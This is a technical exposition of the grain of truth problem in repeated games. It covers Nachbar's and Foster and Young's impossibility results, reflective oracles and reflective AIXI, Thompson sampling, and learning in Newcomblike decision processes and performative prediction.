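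Another example is two matching pennies players who each believe the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability. If the row player initially considers all probabilities equally likely and the column player has shown heads in 6 of 10 rounds, the row player expects heads with probability $7/12$ and shows heads for certain. After a few more tails from the column player, it switches to tails. Its policy therefore depends on the history, which the column player's prior rules out. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, compares this to each player being certain that it is more sophisticated than its opponent.

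The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of policies that contains the best replies to priors over that same class. A class with only one equilibrium policy for each player has this property, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best reply, but no prior over it lets the players learn to predict every policy in it.

### Nachbar's impossibility result

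Nachbar first described the obstacle in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996). The later paper extends the result to players who may randomize and who only come close to maximizing their reward. Wyeth and colleagues list four conditions that cannot all hold in a large class of repeated games:

- Learnability: if both players use policies from the class, each learns to predict the other's actions.
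- Caution and symmetry: if the class contains a policy, it also contains simple variants of it, such as the same policy with the actions swapped, and these are available to either player.
- Purity: for every policy in the class that randomizes, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player has a policy in the class that is a best reply to its prior, or as close to one as desired.

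Matching pennies shows why they conflict.

1. Suppose that consistency holds, so the class contains a best reply for the row player.
2. If this reply randomizes, the actions it chooses between must look equally good to the row player. By purity, the class then contains a deterministic policy that takes only such actions, and this policy is also a best reply. Call it $s$.
3. By caution and symmetry, the column player's class contains a policy that computes what $s$ will do and shows the other side. Nachbar calls this policy the "evil twin" of $s$.
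4. By learnability, a row player that follows $s$ against the evil twin will come to predict its moves. It then expects to lose every round, although tossing a coin would win half of them. So $s$ is not a best reply after all.

The evil twin does not have to be the actual opponent, as long as the row player's prior would let the player learn to predict the twin if they met.

Many natural classes of policies satisfy caution, symmetry and purity, including all policies a finite automaton can carry out and all policies a computer program can carry out. If the players can learn to predict every policy in such a class, then at least one player's best replies are outside it. Nachbar concludes that a prior can avoid this only by leaving out policies that a cautious player would have included, which already assumes part of an equilibrium.

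The theorem does not cover every game. For impatient players, it requires that neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. Defection is such an action in the prisoner's dilemma, which is one reason Kalai and Lehrer's example can work. For players of any patience, Nachbar requires that the most a player can guarantee with a fixed action is less than the lowest payoff the opponent can hold that player to. In matching pennies, these amounts are 0 and ½.

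Other work gives up one of the four conditions. Norman (2022) argues that learnability is too strong a condition, because convergence requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play, not every policy in the class. This weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Wyeth and colleagues instead give up purity, using reflective oracles to build a class whose best replies may have to randomize.

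Players can also converge without consistency. *Belief Learning* reports that in every zero-sum game, players who use a version of the fixed-probability model above come close to equilibrium play if they sometimes choose slightly worse actions. Each player still wrongly assumes that the other's probabilities never change, but this error matters less as play settles down.

### Foster and Young's argument

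Nachbar's theorem is about priors over classes of policies. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumptions about the players' priors and do not even assume that the players are Bayesian. They change the payoffs of matching pennies by small random amounts, drawn once before play begins, and tell each player only its own payoffs. They show that, with probability 1, perfectly rational players fail to learn to predict each other.

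The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose the row player gets 1 for matching on heads and 1.03 for matching on tails. It is indifferent between heads and tails only if it expects its opponent to show heads with probability $1.03/2.03$, or about 0.507. At any other probability, one side is better, and a rational player shows that side with certainty.

The row player's prediction depends on the history so far. There are only finitely many possible histories of each length, so its possible predictions form a countable list. Its own payoffs cannot affect this list, because they give it no information about the column player. If those payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the row player has probability zero of being exactly indifferent at any prediction on the list. The same argument applies to the column player, so with probability 1 neither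 player ever randomizes.

In every round, one of the players loses. The loser chose the side that looked better, so it must have given a probability of around ½ or more to a move that the other player was certain not to make. At least one player's prediction is therefore badly wrong in every round, however long they have been playing.

Players who care about the future could make themselves predictable in more complicated ways, so the full proof needs two more steps. If both players predicted well over a long stretch of rounds, neither could expect to do much better than break even, because its opponent can roughly guarantee breaking even by tossing a coin. A player that clearly favoured one side would let its opponent do better, so both must randomize in every round of the stretch. The row player must then be indifferent between showing heads throughout and showing tails throughout. If the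 stretch is long enough, raising the row player's payoffs for heads always makes showing heads throughout more attractive, so at most one value produces a tie, and the probability of drawing exactly that value is again zero.

The theorem applies to any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all give every action positive probability, provided the changes to the payoffs are small enough. Play also stays away from Nash equilibrium, although average play can still approach one, as it does for no-regret learners in zero-sum games.

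Kalai and Lehrer's theorem remains true in these games, but its condition fails for almost all payoffs. The impossibility depends on exact rationality, since a player that sometimes takes a slightly worse action can randomize without being exactly indifferent. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* presents a later model in which players only nearly maximize their reward. Instead of Bayesian updating, they test a hypothesis about their opponents against recent actions and replace it if it fails.

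### Testing a proposed prior

Designers who plan to let Bayesian agents interact can check for a grain of truth in advance.

1. List the policies to which each agent's prior gives positive weight. If there are countably many policies in a class, some prior gives every one of them positive weight, so the main question is which policies to include.
2. Work out the policy that each agent will actually follow, including how it breaks ties. Compare the memory, computing power and random numbers it needs with those that the listed policies use.
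3. Check that each agent's actual policy is on the other agents' lists. The lists may differ.
4. For each deterministic policy that an agent might follow, construct the opponent that would hurt it most. If that opponent is on the agent's own list and the agent could learn to predict it, Nachbar's argument may apply.
5. Change the payoffs slightly and repeat the check. In games like matching pennies, a prior that passes only for particular payoffs probably relies on exact ties.

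The second step is often enough to show that there is no grain of truth. If an agent considers only opponents with short memories but uses the whole history itself, another agent with the same prior will not consider it a possible opponent. The same agent may still learn to predict tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat has a short memory and does not reason about the agent's prior.

A prior that fails the test may still predict well. Absolute continuity is sufficient for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, and an agent can satisfy it without giving positive weight to the opponent's exact policy. A weaker kind of learning, in which only forecasts for the next round must become accurate, requires even less. If an opponent shows heads with a fixed probability, a player who initially considers all probabilities equally likely gives the true one zero weight, but its forecasts for the next round still converge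 to the true probability.

### What a grain of truth does not guarantee

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees that play approaches some equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. In their prisoner's dilemma, the players' priors determine whether they cooperate or defect forever. *Belief Learning* notes that repeated games between patient players typically have very many equilibrium paths, and the theorem does not determine which one play approaches.

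Players can also remain wrong forever about what would happen if they acted differently. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma use suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. Each player's prior puts 5% on the other using this policy and 95% on permanent defection, so both players have a grain of truth. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying cooperation would be worthwhile only if the weight on suspicious tit-for-tat were above about 12%, so suspicious tit-for-tat is a best reply to each player's prior.

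Both players defect in every round and predict each other perfectly. Since the two candidate policies behave identically as long as nobody cooperates, the weights stay at 5% and 95% forever. Each player's value is 1. If one of them had cooperated in every round, the other would have cooperated from the second round on, and the first player's value would have been 1.8.

The two policies are therefore far from a Nash equilibrium, since either player could gain 0.8 by changing only its own policy. Yet their play exactly matches that of an equilibrium in which both players always defect, whatever the other does. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only this resemblance along the path of play.

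## Building a prior that includes agents like oneself

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed the first large class of policies that contains best replies to priors over the same class. It includes every computable policy, along with Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole class. The construction gives every program access to a device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the device.

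Without such a device, two programs that try to predict each other may never finish. If each player in matching pennies runs the other's program to predict which side the other will show, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. With the device, each program can query the device about the other program instead of running it.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in a single step, even if no program could work out the answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the reflective oracle in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Each question to it is roughly whether a given program $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than a fraction $p$. The program may toss coins, and it may also query the oracle.

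Let $P_T(1 \mid x)$ and $P_T(0 \mid x)$ be the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0, and let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every question:

$$P_T(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1$$

$$P_T(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0$$

If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.7 and no for every $p$ above it. At exactly 0.7 it may answer at random, with any odds. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds, for any $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7.

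Letting the oracle randomize prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 0 with probability $q$ and 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $q$ is greater than ½, the program probably outputs 0. The oracle must then always answer no, which makes $q$ zero.
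- If $q$ is less than ½, the program probably outputs 1. The oracle must then always answer yes, which makes $q$ one.
- If $q$ is exactly ½, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and neither condition applies.

The oracle therefore has to answer with a fair coin flip. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the same reasoning would give $q = 0.3$, because the program would then output 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

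The oracle makes a new random choice each time a program queries it. An opponent can therefore use it to learn an agent's probabilities, but not how the agent's next coin flip will land. An environment designed to do the opposite of whatever the agent does can succeed only half the time against an agent that tosses a fair coin.

The proof that a reflective oracle exists uses a fixed-point theorem, like Nash's proof that equilibria exist. *Reflective Oracles* shows that the two results are closely related. A reflective oracle can find a Nash equilibrium of any finite game, and for suitable finite sets of questions, one can design a game whose equilibria provide the oracle's answers. Roughly speaking, the game has one player for each question of whether a program outputs 1 with probability above $p$. The player's payoff is that probability if it chooses 1 and $p$ if it chooses 0. It therefore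 chooses 1 if the probability is above $p$ and 0 if it is below, and may randomize if they are equal.

### A class that contains its own Bayesian agents

More computing power alone would not solve the problem. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that no program can compute the forecasts of the usual simplicity-weighted mixture. A suitable deterministic oracle could compute them. But if the hypotheses may use this oracle too, forecasts from the mixture over this larger class require a still more powerful oracle. A reflective oracle avoids this regress.

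The construction starts with a list of all programs that can toss coins and consult one particular reflective oracle. Each program takes a history as input and outputs the next percept if it describes an environment, or the next action if it describes a policy.

Some of these programs sometimes run forever, so the probabilities of their outputs add up to less than 1. A binary search using the oracle assigns the missing probability. The first question to the oracle is whether the program outputs 1 with probability above ½. The next is about ¼ or ¾, depending on the answer, and each further question halves the range again. After ten questions, the range is less than a thousandth wide. The value the search converges to becomes the program's new probability of outputting 1, and 0 gets the rest. This step, called completion, does not change the probabilities for programs that always produce an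 output. The search never runs the program, so it cannot get stuck on one that runs forever.

The next step is to form a Bayesian mixture $\xi$ of the completed programs, with weights such as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of a program's shortest description. To predict the next percept, the agent divides the mixture's probability for the longer history by its probability for the history so far. A program can only approximate these probabilities from below, so it cannot compute the ratio directly. Leike and colleagues solve this with a program that queries the oracle about its own completed forecasts for the history so far. Each forecast depends only on forecasts for shorter histories, so this is not circular.

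The completed mixture is therefore one of the environments in the class. It also assigns every history at least $w(\nu)$ times its probability under environment $\nu$, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies whenever the true environment is in the class.

Finally, the agent has to choose an action. Suppose there are two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1. A program with the oracle can compute both values as precisely as necessary, but no finite precision can show that they are exactly equal. The agent therefore uses a program that outputs 1 with probability

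$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + V(\alpha) - V(\beta)\big),$$

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. If the values are 0.6 and 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal.

The resulting policy is a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class of policies. An equally good deterministic policy exists, but Leike and colleagues note that it is typically not in the class. Meulemans and colleagues obtain a grain of truth in a similar way, using an oracle that answers questions about the mixture itself.

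Kusum shows another advantage of including a mixture in its own class, which is that other hypotheses in the class can use its forecasts. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. One hypothesis in the class predicts the even-numbered bits by this rule and copies the mixture's forecasts for the odd-numbered ones. If its description takes 20 bits, including a fixed overhead, the mixture can give the correct even-numbered bit a probability of ½ or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence is. The agent can thus learn a regularity in another agent's behaviour even if it cannot predict the rest.

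The oracle also allows agents that know each other's programs to choose best responses to each other. In matching pennies, suppose the row player's program queries the oracle about whether the column player will probably show heads, and shows heads if the answer is yes. The column player's program makes the same query about the row player and shows the opposite side. If the row player were more likely to show heads, the column player would always show tails, and then so would the row player, which is a contradiction. The programs are consistent only if both players show heads with probability ½, which is the game's equilibrium. Leike and colleagues prove that such mutually optimal policies exist for every game that a program with the oracle can describe.

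### What one can compute in practice

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's answers.

1. List all possible questions to the oracle.
2. At stage $k$, choose a table of answers to the first $k$ questions, using only probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$.
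3. Run the programs in these questions for $k$ steps each, using the table in place of the oracle. Reject the table if its answers violate the two conditions.
4. Extend the table to stage $k+1$. If every possible extension fails, go back and try another table.

Each stage has only finitely many tables, and because a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of tables can continue forever. The search therefore eventually stops going back to any given stage, and its tables converge to a reflective oracle.

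Leike and colleagues describe this kind of program as an anytime algorithm. A user can stop it at any point and get a provisional answer. That answer will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. The search is also very large, with about $10^{30}$ possible tables at stage 10, each covering only ten questions about individual programs and thresholds.

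Even so, the Bayes-optimal policy for this class is easier to approximate than AIXI, since no program's guesses at AIXI's actions always settle on the right answer. Mainly for this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embedded agency. But not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if a program never stops, a reflective oracle can complete its output in any way, so any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle.

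### Bayesian players who know the game

In 2016, Leike and colleagues concluded that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players with priors over the reflective class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, prove this and explicitly construct the class of policies it requires, noting that the 2016 paper did neither.

Their proof uses a mixture of all the policies in the class. Each player predicts the others with this mixture and follows a Bayes-optimal policy that belongs to the class. Every player's actual policy therefore has positive weight in the others' predictions, which is the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires.

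In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never has to randomize to maximize its expected reward. The randomness comes from how the oracle breaks ties.

Wyeth and colleagues also extend the construction to games with more than two actions by using a stricter definition of the oracle. Under this definition, each possible output has a single threshold where the oracle's answer switches from yes to no, and a program's thresholds add up to 1. The earlier definition covered only two outputs and let the oracle randomize anywhere in the gap a program leaves by not stopping.

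### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

The reflective class violates only one of Nachbar's four conditions, purity, which requires every randomizing policy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class. Leike's thesis and Wyeth and colleagues give the same counterexample. In round $t$, a policy queries the oracle for the action that program number $t$ on the list will probably take, and then does the opposite. If program 57 is deterministic, this policy is certain to act differently from it in round 57. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one at some point takes an action that the counterexample never would.

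Nachbar's argument depends on replacing a randomizing best reply with a deterministic one that an "evil twin" can exploit. In the reflective class, this deterministic reply may not exist. The class still contains opponents who ask the oracle what the row player will do and show the other side, but they win only half the rounds against a row player who tosses a fair coin.

Foster and Young's theorem is about payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution. Because there are only countably many programs, with probability 1 none of them can compute the payoffs exactly, and the game is outside the class. Games with computable payoffs are different because players can be exactly indifferent. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the oracle's freedom in completing programs that do not halt gives it enough influence over the mixture to make two actions exactly equal in value.

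So the two results are compatible. Any payoff that a computer can store in full is computable, so the positive result covers games between programs with such payoffs. But convergence may depend on exact ties and on players who break them the way the oracle does. A player who always chose heads in a tie would also be Bayes-optimal, but its policy might not be in the class.

### Priors that expect disaster

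Bayesian agents who don't know the game can play suboptimally even when their priors contain a grain of truth. In the earlier matching pennies example from Leike and colleagues, the row player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails while the column player always shows heads, so the row player wins 2/3 of the rounds and the column player wins 1/3. Either could win every round if the other continued as before, the row player by always showing heads and the column player by repeating tails, tails, heads.

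A simplified prior with two candidate environments shows why the column player doesn't change its behaviour. In the true environment, the row player repeats its pattern whatever the column player does. The second environment is identical as long as the column player shows heads, but the first time the column player shows tails, its reward drops to 0 forever. Let $h$ be the probability that the column player assigns to the second environment.

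If the column player is very patient, always showing heads is worth about 1/3 in both environments. Any other plan is worth at most $1-h$, because it earns nothing if the disaster is real. The column player therefore never shows tails if $h$ is above about 2/3. Its experience cannot change its beliefs, since both environments predict the same observations as long as it shows heads. The row player expects about 2/3 from repeating its pattern, so a disaster probability above about 1/3 is enough to keep it doing so.

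*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls such priors dogmatic. It uses a general theorem that, for any computable policy whose expected reward stays above some positive minimum, some prior makes an agent follow that policy forever. The prior can still give positive weight to every environment in the reflective class.

The example works only if the agent does not know the game. In matching pennies, a player can always win half the rounds on average by tossing a coin, so an agent that knew the rules could not expect to earn 0 forever. Leike and colleagues conclude that no meaningful convergence result for Bayesian agents is possible in unknown games without further assumptions about the prior.

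### Thompson sampling in unknown games

Thompson sampling avoids this trap because the agent acts on one randomly drawn environment at a time. Suppose the column player gives the disaster environment a probability of 99% and the true environment 1%. A Bayes-optimal agent would never show tails. A Thompson sampler draws the true environment once in every 100 draws on average and shows tails, which is optimal there. The disaster does not happen, so the agent can rule out the disaster environment.

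After 500 draws, the chance that the agent has never shown tails is below 1%. This may still be slow, because with $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent has to follow each draw for 44 rounds to cover 99% of the discounted reward. It would therefore first show tails after roughly 4,400 rounds on average.

Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given agent's policy is an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents have different discount factors and do not know the rules, the number of other agents, or that other agents exist.

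The proof treats the game and the other agents' policies as a single environment facing one agent. This environment belongs to the class because a program with access to the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling. The agent is therefore asymptotically optimal in it by the single-agent theorem, and the same argument applies to every other agent.

Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior weights to sum to 1 at this step. The weights $2^{-K}$ sum to less than 1, so an agent that used them as probabilities would sometimes fail to draw any environment. It is not clear that the oracle could fill this gap consistently.

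In matching pennies, two Thompson samplers each end up winning about half the rounds. Either could earn ½ on average by tossing a coin, so in the limit neither earns noticeably less than that, and since their rewards add up to 1, neither can earn noticeably more. Each must also show heads and tails about equally often, or the other could exploit the imbalance.

Thompson sampling also rules out some outcomes that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem allows. For example, it rules out permanent defection by the two suspicious tit-for-tat players, because neither was playing an $\varepsilon$-best response for small $\varepsilon$. Either could have gained by cooperating, and a Thompson sampler with their prior, which put 5% probability on a partner who reciprocates, would try cooperation about once in every 20 draws.

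Experiments like this are dangerous if a disaster is real. The column player above would eventually show tails even though it was 99% sure that it would then lose all future reward. As with other traps, an agent can suffer this loss and still be asymptotically optimal.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies related ideas to language models, treating a model as an agent that draws a hypothesis about its opponent and responds to that hypothesis. Kang proves that such agents' play comes close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. The proof assumes a grain of truth instead of constructing one, and its assumptions exclude games like matching pennies. In the experiments, agents based on Qwen 3.5-27B played against copies of themselves in five games. Those that planned ahead could sustain equilibria that depend on future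 rewards, as the theory predicts. Because the agents played against copies of themselves, the experiments do not show what happens between independently developed agents, which are the paper's main concern.

### The limits of the reflective class

The theorems place no limit on how much computation the agents use or how long they take to converge. Limit-computable policies achieve the guarantee, but a real agent has to act after finitely many steps of computation, so it follows some other policy, which the theorems do not cover. Wyeth and Hutter call unbounded computation the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

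All the agents must also use the same oracle. Suppose two players win if they show the same side of a coin, and each runs a program that shows heads if the oracle predicts that the other probably will, and tails otherwise. One reflective oracle can answer yes to both programs, so both show heads. Another can answer no to both, so both show tails. If one player uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they show different sides and lose, even though each oracle is consistent.

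Wyeth and colleagues describe the shared oracle as a critical assumption that is hard to justify in the real world. They suggest that it might be reasonable for partly cooperative agents, such as members of a common culture. An agent whose environment contains only computable programs does not need a shared oracle, because the class includes every computable environment whichever reflective oracle the agent uses.

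Even if all the assumptions hold, Nash play can be bad for every agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that two Thompson samplers may end up always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, depending on their priors and on chance. Exploration can make this more likely, because if the opponent responds to any defection by defecting forever, a single exploratory defection makes constant defection a best response from then on.

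The guarantee for learning agents also does not cover how they would act after histories that do not occur. If an operator replaces one of the agents or resets the game to an unfamiliar position, the agents still playing may respond badly at first, even if they had long been playing near-best responses.

All these results rely on the independence assumption. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent's subjective environment as depending on its own policy, because the other agents react to what it does. But Wyeth and colleagues show that the agent's own action probabilities cancel out of the formula for that environment. The others can react to its actions, but a change in its policy does not change theirs. When two copies of a Thompson sampler play the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem therefore compares each copy with alternative policies that face the other copy unchanged,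 not with what both would earn if a different program ran in both places.

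## Learning when the environment responds to the policy or contains copies

When two copies of a program play each other, replacing the program changes both sides of the game. Standard learning algorithms do not account for this. They find the actions that yield the most reward given their current policy, and can end up with a policy that yields far less than another available policy would.

### Newcomblike decision processes

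A Newcomblike decision process is a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities $T(s,a,\pi)$ and rewards $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ depend on the policy $\pi$ as well as on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Bell and colleagues introduced the model and applied it to the careful autonomous car described earlier. Drivers have reportedly taken advantage of timid autonomous cars on real roads. The model allows any response to the policy, so the other drivers need not be rational.

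The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in them, while evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box.

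Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs and a predictor that knows the agent's policy. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy takes only the opaque box. That box contains 10 with probability $p$ and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box always contains 5. One-boxing therefore pays $10p$ on average and two-boxing pays $5+10p$. Two-boxing is better by 5 whatever $p$ is, but the policy as a whole earns

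$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p.$$

The best policy is $p=1$, which earns 10. Always two-boxing earns 5.

The problem disappears if the predictor forecasts the action instead of the policy. Suppose it is right 90% of the time whichever action the agent takes. One-boxing then gives an average reward of 9, and two-boxing gives 6. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so a standard learner will learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider predicting the policy more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone who knows its code can predict the probabilities.

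A copy in the prisoner's dilemma creates the same conflict. As calculated earlier, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating at every $p$, but a policy that cooperates with probability $p$ earns $1+p$.

The other player does not have to be an exact copy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes environments with several "dependants", each of which has a policy that is some function of the agent's policy. Suppose that a dependant uses the agent's policy with probability $c$ and otherwise cooperates with a fixed probability $k$. The agent's policy then earns

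$$1+(2c-1)\,p+2(1-c)\,k.$$

Always cooperating is the best policy if $c$ is above ½, and always defecting is best if $c$ is below ½. Comparing single actions does not reveal this threshold, because defecting looks better by 1 for every value of $c$.

### Ratifiable policies

A value-based learner estimates how much reward each action leads to in each state, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning is the best-known example. The learner also has to explore. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small fraction ε of rounds. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimates. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes it favor those actions more strongly.

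Suppose such a learner starts Newcomb's problem with $p=0.5$. One-boxing pays 5 on average and two-boxing pays 10, so the learner takes both boxes more often and $p$ falls. When $p$ reaches 0.1, the averages are 1 and 6. Two-boxing still looks better by 5, but the learner's average reward has fallen from 7.5 to 5.5 per round. More exploration would not correct the estimates, because a learner that rarely takes one box usually finds that box empty when it does.

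A ratifiable policy takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, the policy is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the learner becomes greedy in the limit and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the learner converged to a policy that was not ratifiable, accurate estimates would eventually reveal a better action, and the learner would change its policy.

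A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the policy, but it can be much worse than the best policy. In an example from Bell and colleagues, action $a_1$ always gives a reward 1 higher than $a_2$, but both rewards are much lower if $p$, the probability of $a_1$, is far from ½.

| Problem | Average reward of each action | Value of the policy | Only ratifiable policy | Best policy |
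|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: $10p$; two boxes: $5+10p$ | $5+5p$ | $p=0$, worth 5 | $p=1$, worth 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Cooperate: $2p$; defect: $1+2p$ | $1+p$ | $p=0$, worth 1 | $p=1$, worth 2 |
| Narrow peak | $a_1$: $1-100(p-½)^2$; $a_2$: $-100(p-½)^2$ | $p-100(p-½)^2$ | $p=1$, worth −24 | $p=0.505$, worth about 0.5 |

A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that the actions it keeps taking are all equally good. Always one-boxing meets this condition because it involves only one action, so a learner that settles on one-boxing early and never tries the alternative again can keep earning 10. The best policy in the narrow-peak example fails even this weaker condition.

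Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman optimality equation, which fails in these problems. It requires the value of an optimal policy in each state to equal the value of the best action there. In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy, always one-boxing, has value 10. But the opaque box is always full under that policy, so two-boxing would pay 15 and the equation does not hold. The worst policy, always two-boxing, does satisfy the equation, since its value is 5 and the best action under it also pays 5.

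In a symmetric game against an opponent who uses the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two copies each choose $a$ or $b$. Both get 2 if they both choose $a$, both get 1 if they both choose $b$, and otherwise they get nothing. There are three ratifiable policies: always choosing $a$, always choosing $b$, and choosing $a$ with probability ⅓. A learner that mostly chooses $b$ at the start may therefore never switch to $a$, even though both copies would get twice as much if they did.

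### Learners that never settle

In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper described in 1976, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. In the version that Bell and colleagues study, the man gets a reward of 10 if he escapes, and Death chooses each city with the same probability as the man's policy. If the man stays with probability $p$, the expected reward is $10(1-p)$ for staying and $10p$ for fleeing, so the policy's expected reward is $20p(1-p)$. The best policy is a fair coin flip, which has an expected reward of 5 and is also the only ratifiable policy.

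An ε-greedy learner cannot converge to this policy because it always has a favourite action. If it explores in 1% of rounds, its favourite city gives an average reward of 0.1 and the other city gives 9.9. Once the estimates reflect this, the other city becomes the favourite and the rewards swap, so the learner keeps switching. Its average reward is only about 0.2 per round.

Softmax learners can do better because they can choose actions with intermediate probabilities. Bell and colleagues simulated them in a variant where a man who meets Death in Aleppo keeps half his reward. The best policy is then to flee with probability ⅔, which earns about 6.7. They ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each of many cooling schedules and found that the learners converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough.

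Bell and colleagues also constructed the Repellor Problem, in which slow cooling does not help. There are three actions, and the expected reward of action $a_i$ is

$$\pi(a_{i+1})+4\cdot 13^3\,\pi(a_i)\prod_j\big(\pi(a_j)-\tfrac14\big),$$

where $a_1$ follows $a_3$, and the second term applies only if every action has a probability of at least ¼. The only ratifiable policy gives each action probability ⅓. Near that policy, making an action more likely also makes it pay more. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, for example, the three actions pay about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The learner therefore makes the first action still more likely, which takes it further from the ratifiable policy. Far from that policy only the first term remains, and the learner chases a cycle. If it always takes $a_1$, then $a_3$ pays best, and if it always takes $a_3$, then $a_2$ pays best. Bell and colleagues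 prove that a softmax learner whose temperature tends to zero almost surely never converges, provided it keeps exploring and updates all its estimates at the same rate.

Simpler games may have the same effect. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the learner's own policy, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10, ε-greedy learners switched between the three actions in ever longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither these learners nor slowly cooling softmax learners converge in this game. Failing to converge is an advantage here, since the ratifiable policy of choosing at random averages −3 per round. A learner that explores in 1% of rounds and otherwise repeats one action mostly draws with its copy and averages about −0.09 per round.

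### Retraining predictive models

Forecasts can also change what they forecast. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study such cases by letting the data distribution $D(\theta)$ depend on the parameters $\theta$ of the deployed model. The usual response to a change in the data is to retrain the model, deploy it and repeat. If this process converges, it reaches a performatively stable model, which has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it generates itself. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it generates itself. Performative stability corresponds to ratifiability for policies.

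In one of their examples, a coin's bias depends on the prediction and on a feature $X$, which is 1 or −1. A model with parameter $\theta$ predicts heads with probability $½+\theta X$, and the true probability is $½+\mu X+s\theta X$. For squared loss, the stable model is $\theta=\mu/(1-s)$ and the optimal model is $\theta=\mu/(1-2s)$.

Suppose $\mu$ and $s$ are both 0.2. Retraining from $\theta=0$ gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.25. When $X=1$, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, which is the true probability under that model. The optimal model has $\theta=⅓$ and predicts 83%, although the true probability under this model is 77%. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

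Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$s<\frac{\kappa}{\beta}.$$

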